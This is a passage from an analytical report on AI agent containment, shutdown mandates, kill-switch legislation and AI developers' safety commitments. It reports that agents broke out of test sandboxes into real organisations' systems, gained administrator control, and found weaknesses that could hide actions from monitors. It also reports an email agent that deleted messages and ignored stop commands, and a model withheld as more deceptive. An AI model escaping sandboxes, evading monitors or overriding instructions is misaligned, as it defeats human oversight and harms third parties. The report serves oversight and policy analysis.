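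Wijk and colleagues took no payment from OpenAI and saw more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. But they had only six days on site and concentrated on 7 to 13 July. They did not examine the earlier training incidents, OpenAI's own investigation or its planned fixes. The account of who missed which warning therefore comes mainly from OpenAI.

### Anthropic and its contractor

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to check its own hacking tests. According to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that its models had entered the real systems of three organisations. The tests ran in an environment from Irregular, an outside contractor. In each test, a model was told to break into fictional computers and that it had no internet access. The models did have access because of a misunderstanding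 between Anthropic and Irregular, and neither company had noticed.

In the most serious case, a model reached a database and obtained several hundred rows of real data. In another, a model's code ran on 15 computers unrelated to the test. Anthropic had managed to contact two of the three organisations by 30 July, and neither had detected the intrusion.

The tests ran on infrastructure with no access to Anthropic's sensitive internal systems or customer data. This protected Anthropic, but the boundary protecting everyone else was open. That may not have been deliberate, but it fits the argument from incentives, because a company is more likely to look for gaps that could hurt it than for gaps that could let its agents hurt others.

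Anthropic began its review on 23 July and found all three incidents by the next day, although evidence of the earliest had been in its records since April. In a letter to the company, the office of US Representative Casar argued that nothing suggested Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

In September, Anthropic reported a fourth incident, from January, in a set of runs that its first review had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. In July it had described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to misbehaviour by the models, which seemed to believe they were in a simulation. It now thinks the models interpreted the evidence in a biased way and acted recklessly, but it still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended.

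### What more money would have changed

More spending would probably have helped OpenAI detect the problem sooner. It already had software that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. The company made that estimate with hindsight, so the version it had in July might have done worse.

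Companies can also fund a second barrier. OpenAI is adding two independent layers of network isolation for risky work, so that one flaw should no longer let an agent out. It describes its overall response, which included pausing some training, as a substantial engineering effort with significant costs and delays, but gives no figure. Anthropic has lent 150 product engineers to security work, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*.

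It is less clear that more money would have helped the late May warning reach the people who handled the July crash. For that, OpenAI needed an owner responsible for the whole boundary. The team that saw agents online would then have known whom to tell, and the owner would have had a reason to question the 27 June decision. The owner might have made the same decision, but would at least have known about both events.

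Cost does not seem to explain the shared credential either, since OpenAI removed it from new work within two days of the crash. An owner who had to justify it every few months might have ended it earlier. Ending it earlier would not have been enough, because the agents got out again after OpenAI removed it.

Anthropic mainly needed verification. Before the first test, someone could have spent a few minutes trying to open an outside website from inside the environment. The runs involved each lasted about 10 to 34 hours, so a person or program watching the logs would have had time to step in. Anthropic acknowledges that checking all the internet connections beforehand and monitoring the logs live would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

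That simple check would not have been enough at OpenAI, which had tested and validated its sandbox. The agents got out by combining flaws that nobody knew about. To find these flaws in advance, OpenAI would have needed skilled people or other AI agents to spend a long time trying to escape, which costs far more than a quick test.

Better test questions might have made agents less likely to try to cross the boundary. OpenAI found that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the hacking test, and some may have had no solution. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Someone who checked the tasks first could have removed the impossible ones, or given agents a way to report them and stop.

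A contract should also state who verifies a boundary, because each side can easily assume the other has done it. Anthropic has said it is approaching the fixes as if the responsibility were its alone. The retailer could do the same for its scheduling tool by having whoever connects the tool test what it can reach and keep the result, whatever the supplier has promised.

### What segmentation cannot do

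Boundaries weaken as companies change their systems. OpenAI warns that gaps often come from human error or from several unrelated changes over days or weeks. Suppose the retailer makes 40 changes a week and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of opening a gap. The chance of at least one gap is about 4% in a week, 41% in three months and 88% in a year. With a yearly audit, a gap would probably open before the end of the year and might stay open for months. An automated weekly test would cost more to set up, but if it worked, no gap would last longer than a week.

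Suppliers are outside the company's boundaries. The retailer can restrict what the scheduling tool reaches, but it cannot see how the supplier protects its own staff's passwords or tests its updates. The six agencies recommend a list of approved tools and versions that the company checks regularly. The list helps with known versions, but a supplier can introduce a flaw in an update that passes every check. Anthropic has set security requirements for outside partners that test its unreleased models without the usual safeguards. A small retailer has less bargaining power with a large software company, so its best option may be to give the supplier less access.

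More capable agents may also find gaps that people miss. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that researchers think better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents. An ordinary refund agent is much less likely to attack its surroundings than a model that OpenAI has told to hack something after switching off its safeguards. But criminals may soon use agents like OpenAI's, so the retailer's boundaries may have to withstand them even if its own agents behave well.

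A segmented agent can still do harm inside its own area. The agencies give the example of an agent that is required to maximise a system's uptime and turns off security updates to avoid restarts. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported in August that an Anthropic model took unauthorised actions on the internet during a test. The testers had deliberately given it internet access, so there was no boundary for it to cross.

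If the retailer's refund agent can pay up to $200 at a time and makes 5,000 refunds a day, it could lose $1 million in a day without touching another system. A daily cap of $50,000 would limit the loss but also hold up genuine refunds on a busy day. Without a cap, someone has to notice the problem and stop the agent. Segmentation makes the agent easier to stop, because staff can cut off refunds while the rest of the company keeps working.

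## Shutdown mandates

The means of stopping an agent is often called a kill switch, but the term conflates four things that a company has to arrange separately: the technical capability to stop the agent, someone's authority to stop it, the conditions under which that person must do so, and a duty to test the arrangement. A *shutdown mandate* is a standing order from a company's leaders, or a legal duty, that specifies when staff must stop an agent and who does it. *Stop authority* is a named person's right to stop an agent without first asking those who profit from its operation.

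### One part without the others

Suppose the retailer's refund agent starts repeatedly paying the same customers at two in the morning. The engineer on duty has the technical ability to cut its access in a minute, but she isn't authorized to switch off a system that belongs to customer service. She calls that department's manager, who is asleep.

At another company, the chief executive has given the night supervisor written authority to stop any agent at any hour. The supervisor has no login for the server the agents run on and does not know who has one, so he can watch the agents but cannot stop them.

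The conditions for a shutdown are the easiest part of a mandate to write down. A company may order its staff to stop an AI agent when refunds pass $50,000 in a day, without assigning anyone to do it or giving anyone a screen that shows the day's total. The order would look good in an audit, but nobody would be ready to carry it out if refunds passed the limit at night.

An insurer might require a shutdown test every December from a company that has made no other preparations for a shutdown. The company would fail the test, but its managers would learn what was missing while no money was at stake. A company that can't do everything at once should probably start with a test.

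Existing rules mainly cover the ability to shut a system down and who is responsible for doing so. For example, Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires a stop function, and NIST provides for staff to deactivate a system.

### The email agent

Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI alignment, gave an OpenClaw agent access to her inbox and asked it to suggest emails to archive or delete. She told it to do nothing without her approval, but it began deleting emails. She typed commands such as "Stop Openclaw", but it continued until she ran to her computer and ended the process. Entrepreneur's *Why Executives Are Suddenly Very Nervous About Autonomous AI*, an opinion article, describes the incident based on a report by Business Insider.

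The inbox seems to have been too large for the agent's working memory. Agents on long tasks compress earlier parts of a conversation to make room, and this may have removed her instruction to wait.

Yue had the authority to stop the agent, since it was her own inbox, and it was obvious that the agent should stop. But a typed command is only more text for the model to interpret. To shut the agent down regardless of how the model interpreted her messages, she had to end the program at her computer. One second-hand anecdote can't show how often agents ignore typed commands, but it is a good reason not to count such commands as a shutdown capability. Many companies run agents on rented servers, so their staff would have no computer on hand where they could end the program.

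### Stopping a payment agent

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), one of the six agencies behind the May guidance, published further advice on 20 August 2026, as reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. The NCSC plans to replace this interim advice with formal guidance. The advice is mainly for organisations that give agents a lot of autonomy.

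According to Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, the NCSC wants organisations to be able to "pull the plug" on an agent immediately. It warns that staff may have to restrict the agent's network access and break its connection to the model, as well as stop its process.

For an agent that pays invoices, a full stop has six steps, and each depends on preparation.

| Step | What may happen if staff skip it | What the company needs beforehand |
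|---|---|---|
| Halt the process | The agent keeps paying | A control outside the agent, and a list of every place it runs |
| Revoke its credentials | Anyone with a copy of the login can still pay | A login that only this agent uses, and a list of its keys and open sessions |
| Cut network and model access | A part of the agent that staff overlooked keeps working | Network blocks that one person can switch on |
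| Find instructions already sent | Payments in the queue still go out | Logs that the agent cannot alter, and a list of connected systems |
| Reverse what staff can reverse | The money stays with the wrong people | A contact at the bank, and staff who know its deadlines |
| Continue the work by other means | Suppliers go unpaid, and managers press for an early restart | People who can still do the job by hand |

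A faulty update could make the invoice agent pay every invoice twice. If the company handles 80 invoices a day at an average of $900, and the fault begins when the office opens, the agent will have paid 40 invoices twice by the time a supplier calls four hours later. The duplicates would total $36,000.

The head of accounts payable can halt the agent in a minute, and its dashboard will then show no activity. But 25 of the duplicate payments are still in the bank's queue and will go out that evening. If a clerk finds them in time and the bank cancels them, the company keeps $22,500. The other 15 have already gone out, so the company has to either ask suppliers to return $13,500 or deduct it from their next invoices. If those payments had gone to a fraudster, the company could not expect to recover the money either way.

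An opinion article in Gulf News warns, with a similar payment example, that a quiet dashboard can wrongly suggest the problem has ended. Staff have to check whether each instruction is pending, complete or still possible to stop. They can do this only if they know which systems the agent reaches, so the register and separate logs that the retailer funded for segmentation also help here.

The NCSC counts software keys, access grants and sessions that are already logged in among an agent's credentials, so changing one password may not shut the agent out. If the agent shares a login with the payroll system, revoking that login also stops the payroll, and someone will hesitate to do it. Credentials that expire within an hour reduce this problem, because the agent loses access unless something renews them.

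Companies are most likely to neglect the last step, because they bought the agent to avoid the manual work. If a clerk needs ten minutes to pay an invoice by hand, 80 invoices take more than 13 hours. Two clerks with six productive hours each could not quite keep up, and a company that has moved both to other jobs could pay only the most urgent suppliers. The company also needs to decide who may approve a restart. The agent's owner will want it running again quickly, so security or internal audit should have to agree that staff have finished the checks.

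The NCSC suggests running experiments in office hours at first, when more people can watch, and extending them to nights and weekends only once the controls have proved effective. It also encourages organisations to make an agent's activity easy for outsiders to trace. This matters for shutdown because a supplier or a stranger may notice the fault first and need to know whom to contact.

### Knight Capital

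Stock traders dealt with fast, automated errors long before companies had AI agents. On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a US broker that handled about 10% of trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million because of a fault that ran for about 45 minutes. The main account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the US stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission.

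The fault was in a router, a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. Knight had stopped using one of the router's functions, called Power Peg, in 2003 but left the code in place. In 2005 it moved the counter Power Peg used to determine when an order was complete, and did not retest the function. In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for the router that reused the signal that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied this code to only seven of the eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

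From about 8 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them. When the market opened at 9:30, the eighth server began filling orders without detecting when they were complete. It generated more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks from 212 customer orders. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold another $3.15 billion that it would have to buy back.

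Senior staff saw the positions growing as soon as the market opened. The positions were building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block an order. The monitoring screen did not display limits or raise alarms, and it lagged when trading was heavy.

Knight had no procedure for halting the router when it malfunctioned, and its technology staff had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. The staff looked for the cause while the router kept trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated Power Peg on those as well and increased the losses.

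Knight lost an average of about $10 million a minute. If the losses had built up evenly, disconnecting the router after ten minutes would have limited them to roughly $100 million. The SEC noted in 2013 that Knight had an automatic shutdown for some strategies of one trading group, so the firm was able to build such a control. Engineers naturally want to find a fault before they turn anything off, and without a rule requiring a shutdown, they had no obvious moment to stop looking.

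### What the chief executive certified

The SEC had adopted a rule to prevent this kind of accident in November 2010. Rule 15c3-5 requires brokers with direct access to the market to have controls that block erroneous orders and orders beyond a set financial limit. Firms must review the controls regularly, and every year the chief executive must certify that the controls comply with the rule.

The SEC found that Knight broke the rule on both counts. Its controls were inadequate, partly because none compared the orders leaving the router with the orders entering it. Its reviews were also poor, because staff had mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without asking what would happen if the router malfunctioned.

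Knight's chief executive signed the certificate in March 2012, about four months before the accident. The rule required him to certify that the controls complied, but the text he signed referred to "processes" for complying, which is a weaker claim. The SEC accepted that this was a drafting mistake and that he had not noticed it; he thought he was certifying compliance. Eight senior employees had already signed similar statements to him, in a report with much the same mistake, and all believed that Knight complied. He also knew that staff were still adding important systems to the written description of the controls.

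All nine were wrong, but none seems to have lied. In the same way, BP's leaders could look at a low injury rate and sincerely think that Texas City was becoming safer. The certificate proves that a chief executive received a report and then signed a document, but not that he knew how anyone would disconnect the router, or that he had asked.

The rule did give the SEC a standard for judging Knight's controls. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty, its first under the rule, and Knight had to pay for an independent consultant to review its controls. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings. The penalty was less than 3% of the trading loss, so it probably gave other firms less reason to improve than the loss itself did. Some chief executives may also have prevented accidents by asking a good question before signing, but we can't tell from one failure how common this is.

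A certificate could be more useful if it required the chief executive to state the date of the last test and how many minutes staff took to disconnect the router. The chief executive then couldn't sign unless someone had run the test. An AI agent is less predictable than Knight's router, so its controls need testing at least as much.

### How long to investigate

Knight's staff kept the system running while they investigated. OpenAI reverses this default for the most severe monitoring alerts. According to Gulf News, the company says relevant activity should pause unless responders establish within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is false. Under this rule, a responder who is still unsure by then should pause the agent without first having to persuade anyone else.

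Such a rule might have mattered on 27 June, when OpenAI's responders saw no need to stop the hacking test after a security alert. If the alert had been classified as most severe, they would have had to show that it was false. But the rule's effect depends on that classification, and people who want a test to continue have a reason to call an alert moderate.

Thirty minutes is also too long for some systems. At its average rate of loss, Knight would have lost about $300 million in that time. The retailer's refund agent could lose $1 million over 24 hours, or about $21,000 in half an hour. A company can work out its own time limit by dividing the loss it will tolerate by the loss per minute. If the retailer will accept a $5,000 loss, its staff have about seven minutes to stop the agent. If the limit is a few seconds, no person can respond in time, and the company needs an automatic stop.

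### Proposed laws

US Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in. The bill covers AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop. It applies to companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, the Secretary of Homeland Security would have to require these companies to maintain the ability to stop running a system, cut off its users and shut it down.

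The bill also lets the Secretary order a proportionate response, up to a full shutdown, after finding that a serious incident has occurred. The company can ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours but must obey in the meantime, and the government must check that it has. Refusing could cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million a day. At the lower rate, a company without a shutdown capability could face $730 million in penalties over a year, far more than the capability is likely to cost.

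The qualifying incidents include an AI system sabotaging a shutdown order, hiding its actions from monitors, or causing at least ten deaths or $100 million of damage that nobody intended. They exclude anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) presents the bill as a response to OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face, which happened during a structured test. A lawyer could argue that the testing ends once agents attack a real company, but OpenAI could argue the opposite, so Congress should settle the point in the bill's text.

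The bill does not expressly require a company to test its switch. The Secretary would publish voluntary shutdown standards that could recommend tests, but a company might still use its switch for the first time in an emergency. The bill also does not require a company to stop a system on its own initiative when something goes wrong.

In August 2026, Lieu called for Congress to pass the bill by the end of 2026 (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). By late October it had 12 cosponsors, including two Republicans, but was still in committee, according to PolicyRisk's *AI Kill Switch Act*. It will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

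In the Senate, the Republican John Kennedy proposed an AI Emergency Button Act in September. It would also require a kill switch for advanced models, but the companies would decide when to use it. The decision would therefore rest with people who profit from the system, unless a company gave someone else the authority to stop it. On 16 September, Kennedy tried to pass the bill by a faster route that needed every senator's consent, but his fellow Republican Rand Paul objected, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions, and proposed a committee to study the risks. Kennedy refused because another study could cause delay. The Senate could still take up the bill through its ordinary process.

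The thresholds in the House bill partly address Paul's concern, since they exclude small medical software firms. But a small firm's product may run on a large developer's model, and the product would stop working if the government shut down that model.

California has come closest to requiring proof that a shutdown works. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of some powerful models to be able to shut them down fully. On 18 September 2026 he signed an executive order that revived the idea, but only for study. It gave officials and outside experts until 16 November to recommend changes to state law, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*. In the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026), Jason Goldman, one of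 the four experts, said that whether anyone can reliably shut down a model is among the hardest questions in AI safety governance.

In November, the panel recommended that developers of large systems demonstrate that they can shut down their models in an emergency, and that state officials be able to order a shutdown when a company refuses to contain a dangerous system. It also recommended requiring developers to report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, promised to work quickly with legislators on shutdown authority. None of this is law yet, and legislators can propose bills from 7 December.

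Even if all these proposals passed, most companies that use agents would not have to do anything. The invoice company doesn't develop large models, so its shutdown mandate would still have to come from its own leaders.

### When stopping does harm

A shutdown can interrupt services that people depend on, as IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* points out. This objection is serious, but its strength depends on how much harm a pause would do and how likely the alarm is to be real.

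Suppose a faulty refund agent would lose the retailer $80,000 in the two hours staff need to investigate, and pausing it for that long costs $3,000 in overtime and annoyed customers. If the pause prevents the whole loss, it is worthwhile whenever the chance of a fault is above $3,000 ÷ $80,000, or about 4%. If a fault in an agent that orders fresh food for the shops would cost the same, but a two-hour pause would leave shelves empty and cost $60,000, staff should wait until they are 75% sure there is a fault. Much of the damage may have happened by then.

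A fallback plan lowers the cost of a pause. If the shops can repeat last week's order automatically, a pause might cost only $10,000, and staff should stop the agent once the chance of a fault reaches 12.5%. Leaders who fund a fallback therefore let staff stop the agent much earlier. The House bill would similarly require the Secretary to consider letting operations switch to a backup system or an earlier version of the model. The Secretary would also have to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, and smaller measures such as slowing a system down or disabling one capability. The retailer could likewise block only refunds above $20.

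For some services, no fallback will be good enough. A hospital that cannot treat patients safely without an agent, for example, should avoid situations where it may have to switch the agent off.

### Fear of a false alarm

If the night engineer stops the refund agent every time the chance of a fault reaches the 4% threshold, she could be wrong 24 times out of 25 and still save the company money. But everyone can see the $3,000 cost of each false alarm, while the losses she prevents are much harder to see. If her manager complains after the third false alarm, she will wait longer the next time.

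Leaders can protect the employee who is responsible for stopping an agent by putting her authority in writing, ruling out any penalty for a stop made in good faith, and leaving false alarms out of her appraisal. Her manager should not be the agent's owner. These protections are easy to uphold until the first expensive false alarm, when the head of customer service demands to know who switched off the refunds. Staff will learn more about whether it is safe to stop an agent from the chief executive's answer than from the written policy.

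Someone might use the protection carelessly, or stop a rival department's agent out of spite. Leaders can have another team review each stop afterwards and improve the alarms that were wrong. They could also set limits that stop an agent automatically, so that nobody has to take the blame for a decision. But an attacker who learned the limit could trigger it to halt refunds on the busiest day of the year.

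### Copies that other people run

A company can't stop a model that someone else is running. Jason Rebholz, who runs a company that monitors agents, told IT Brew that a universal kill switch is nearly impossible to implement today, and compared it to shutting down the internet worldwide. A developer can stop serving a model from its own computers, but it has no control over the copies once it has published the model for anyone to download.

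This is a strong objection to any law meant to stop a dangerous model everywhere. It matters much less to the invoice company, which only has to keep one agent out of its bank account. Rebholz recommends that companies control their own agents and defend themselves against everyone else's with ordinary security methods. Segmentation also helps, because a criminal who copied the invoice agent and ran it in another country could not use it to make a payment without valid credentials.

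Agents inside purchased software are a harder case because it may be unclear whether the supplier or the customer's chief information officer can stop them. The customer should agree in the contract who can do so, and keep its own way of cutting the connection in case it cannot reach the supplier at night.

An agent might also disable its own off switch. OpenAI's agents gained administrator control of an internal service in July, so this is now a plausible concern for developers. The switch should be on a system that the agent can't reach. The invoice agent is much less capable, but an attacker who took it over could also try to disable its switch.

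### Rehearsals

A company can find many of these problems by rehearsing a shutdown. For example, an auditor could tell the night supervisor that the refund agent is paying customers twice, then time how long it takes until no more money can leave. Staff would have to find the payments in the queue, call the bank and process refunds by hand for an hour. If six people took part for four hours twice a year, at the retailer's rate of $80 an hour, the rehearsals would cost $3,840 a year in staff time, plus the cost of interrupting refunds.

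Companies should hold some shutdown rehearsals at night and without warning. If the engineers know the date, they can make sure beforehand that the right people are awake and the passwords work. Companies should also repeat a rehearsal after they connect the agent to a new system, because the earlier one didn't test everything the agent can now reach.

Rehearsals have risks of their own. Knight ran a disaster recovery test one weekend in October 2011, and on Monday morning one of its trading desks kept using the test data by mistake and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight added a check of the test data to its checklist but did not ask more broadly whether its systems could send erroneous orders. A wider review might have found the router's missing controls ten months before they cost the firm $460 million.

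## Commitments tested at AI developers

Several times in 2026, leaders of the companies that build the most advanced AI models had to choose between an oversight safeguard and a product. OpenAI had already faced a similar choice over computing power.

### The 20% pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. The company promised to give the team, over four years, 20% of the computing power it had secured by that date. Keeping this promise meant giving researchers chips that the company could otherwise use to train models or serve customers.

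The pledge was smaller than it sounds, because it was a share of the computing power OpenAI had secured by 2023. If that was 100 units, the team was promised 20, to be spread over four years. If OpenAI's supply then tripled every year, those 20 units would equal about 7% of it after one year and 2% after two.

In May 2024, after ten months, the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that his team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had become a lower priority than products. Fortune then reported, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received anything close to 20% and that the company had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said Leike was right that OpenAI had a lot more to do.

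After closing the team, OpenAI could no longer give it the promised computing power, though it could argue that the four years would run until 2027 and that its other teams also did safety research.

Outsiders could not check the pledge even while the team existed. OpenAI had not published how much computing power it had or how it would count the team's share, so only employees could know whether the team received it. Until that May, under the company's exit agreements, departing staff could lose shares they had already earned if they criticised it. OpenAI said it had never taken anyone's shares, and it dropped the terms after journalists reported them.

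OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) gives another figure of 20%, this time for monitoring. It estimates that OpenAI's new monitoring system needs about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. Small detectors check a model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more computing power. OpenAI says it already devotes this much to monitoring, which makes the figure better evidence of commitment than a promise. But the computing power goes to monitoring rather than research, and the total depends on how much work OpenAI monitors. If OpenAI monitored a third of everything its models do, monitoring would add less than 7% to the computing power needed to run them.

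The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that OpenAI also said it was "investing significantly more" in the ability to step in quickly when models misbehave. This promise is almost impossible to break, because the company can decide what counts as significant.

### A committee that can halt a release

OpenAI began as a nonprofit and reorganised in October 2025 to make raising money easier. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls a for-profit company. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the reorganisation after OpenAI made several commitments. On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission of ensuring that advanced AI benefits all of humanity, not shareholders' profits. The nonprofit board's Safety and Security Committee can require the company to reduce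 a risk and can halt the release of a model.

The committee existed before the agreements. *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025) describes it as a panel of four led by Zico Kolter, who runs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. Kolter does not sit on the for-profit company's board, but he can attend all its meetings. Another member is Paul Nakasone, a retired general who led US Cyber Command. Altman left the panel in 2024.

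Kolter declined to tell O'Brien whether the committee had ever held back a model, but in May 2026 he had to answer in court as a witness in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. Not For Private Gain (2026), a review by members of two advocacy groups that have criticised OpenAI, quotes his testimony that the committee had formally requested a delay twice and had caused other delays by asking for more information, and that the company had not pushed back. Sworn testimony about an actual delay is some of the best evidence of commitment from any developer. The evidence would be stronger if the public knew which models the committee held back and for how long, because a two-month delay is a much greater sacrifice for the company than a two-day one.

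The committee's resources are harder to see. Its members are part-time directors. The agreements require the company to give the nonprofit free staff and other resources, but Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that anyone works full-time on helping the nonprofit oversee the company, although the nonprofit had hired people to make grants. At the trial, a lawyer asked Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, whether the nonprofit had its own safety researchers. Taylor replied that the company does the research and "ensures safety", and that the nonprofit makes grants. If the committee has no staff, it has the authority to oversee the company but not the time, like the clerks who were meant to check payments. It would also depend on the company's employees to tell it which risks need attention.

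According to *OpenAI Report Card*, another critical review, nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. The second of the two who do not is Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined on 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline in the agreements. The review calls this the bare minimum, but it is what OpenAI promised, and the company could have met the deadline with someone less worried about AI.

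### Does the committee's authority cover training and testing?

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were part of an internal test, so a committee that could only halt releases would have had no power to stop it. OpenAI's investigation also found that training may have accidentally reinforced some of the agents' behaviour, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Some of the decisions that mattered were therefore made long before any release.

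The agreements let the committee oversee safety practices in "model development and deployment", which seems to include training and testing, but the strongest power they mention is halting a release. The details are in a contract between the nonprofit and the company. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI had not published this contract by September. OpenAI also had not explained which decisions it counts as safety and security decisions. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, says the committee "may" oversee decisions at each stage, which leaves unclear whether the company has to ask the committee.

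Wider authority would disrupt OpenAI's work more, because part-time directors could not approve every experiment without delaying research. OpenAI could instead require their approval only for the largest training runs and any test that switches off a model's safeguards. That rule would have covered the hacking test, so at least one person outside the research teams would have had to think about it before it began.

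### GPT-6 Astra and the rules for critical models

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets rules for developing and releasing dangerous models. If a model reached the "critical" level in a field such as hacking, OpenAI would halt its development until the company had specified adequate safeguards. This could delay a model close to release by months.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI decided that it could not rule out critical-level cyber capabilities in its next model, Astra. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused any work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements but continued the rest. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached the critical level, and the company released GPT-6 Astra that month. The safety committee could have stopped the release, so it presumably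 accepted the safeguards.

Not For Private Gain objects that OpenAI should have updated the framework before any model became critical. The framework, last updated in April 2025, did not say which safeguards a critical model would need. OpenAI therefore wrote the requirements during Astra's development and decided for itself when it had met them. It is hard to write detailed safeguards for a model that hasn't been built, and the requirements did delay OpenAI's work. Amelia Glaese, an OpenAI vice-president, said the protections may "sometimes slow, pause, or stop legitimate work" for customers, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says upcoming model is so capable it requires stronger guardrails*.

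In May 2026 OpenAI published a second, narrower set of rules to comply with California's SB 53 and the EU code. OpenAI commits to working with outside testers in its older framework, but in the new rules it says only that it "may" ask for their input. The new rules also apply mainly to models that people outside the company can use. OpenAI has a reason to promise less in them, because California can penalise it for breaking them.

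### The August and September pauses

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It soon introduced a more restricted way to run code, then checked each project before letting it resume. For two weeks it also stopped reinforcement learning on the latest models it planned to release. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and learns from scored results. OpenAI delayed its largest planned run until 28 August.

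OpenAI's two-week pause in AI training was partial, as smaller training runs and tests continued (Fortune, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026). Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company also moved resources towards safety.

In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, Altman describes the pause as something OpenAI had always promised, writing that the company had said it would act if capabilities outstripped safety work. Such a promise is easy to keep because OpenAI decides when it applies and what counts as acting. The hold on the largest run had a clearer condition, which was more evidence that OpenAI's models behaved as intended. But OpenAI also judged that evidence, and it restarted the run ten days after announcing the hold.

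The second pause began in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and running them internally. It then had teams of agents try to escape from its systems. They succeeded, and the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's account of agents leaving sandboxes, moving between systems and reaching the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and says it found no easy route online that agents could have used without its monitors noticing.

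Training and internal use resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. OpenAI announced this on 23 October, so for three weeks people outside the company could have thought the pause was still in force. Shortly before restarting, OpenAI had written in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to document their safety measures before continuing such training runs.

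METR and Redwood Research, the two outside groups that had investigated the Hugging Face break-in, could check part of this work. On 22 October they reported that a pilot review had found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected the safeguards on its live systems. The two groups had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

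OpenAI had therefore restarted the main work from both pauses well before December. As of 1 September it was still holding back some smaller experiments.

### Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September OpenAI said it would not release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, to the public. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model was less "lazy" than the previous one but did not stay reliably enough within what users had authorised. It also fell short in reporting its work to users. ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* adds that it was reportedly more deceptive than earlier versions.

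Reviewers had criticised aspects of GPT-6 Astra, so by withholding the unreleased model, OpenAI gave up a chance to offer its customers something better. But it could still sell GPT-6 Astra, so the decision cost it less than cancelling its only advanced product would have. Outsiders could not test the unreleased model to confirm that it was deceptive, but OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public and would have had little reason to invent such a problem.

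OpenAI did not say whether it would keep testing GPT-6.1 Astra internally. Most of the known incidents with the company's agents happened in internal work. A model that ignores the limits of a task could do so in a test as well as in a customer's office, so shelving it protects only customers if internal testing continues.

### The Medicare files

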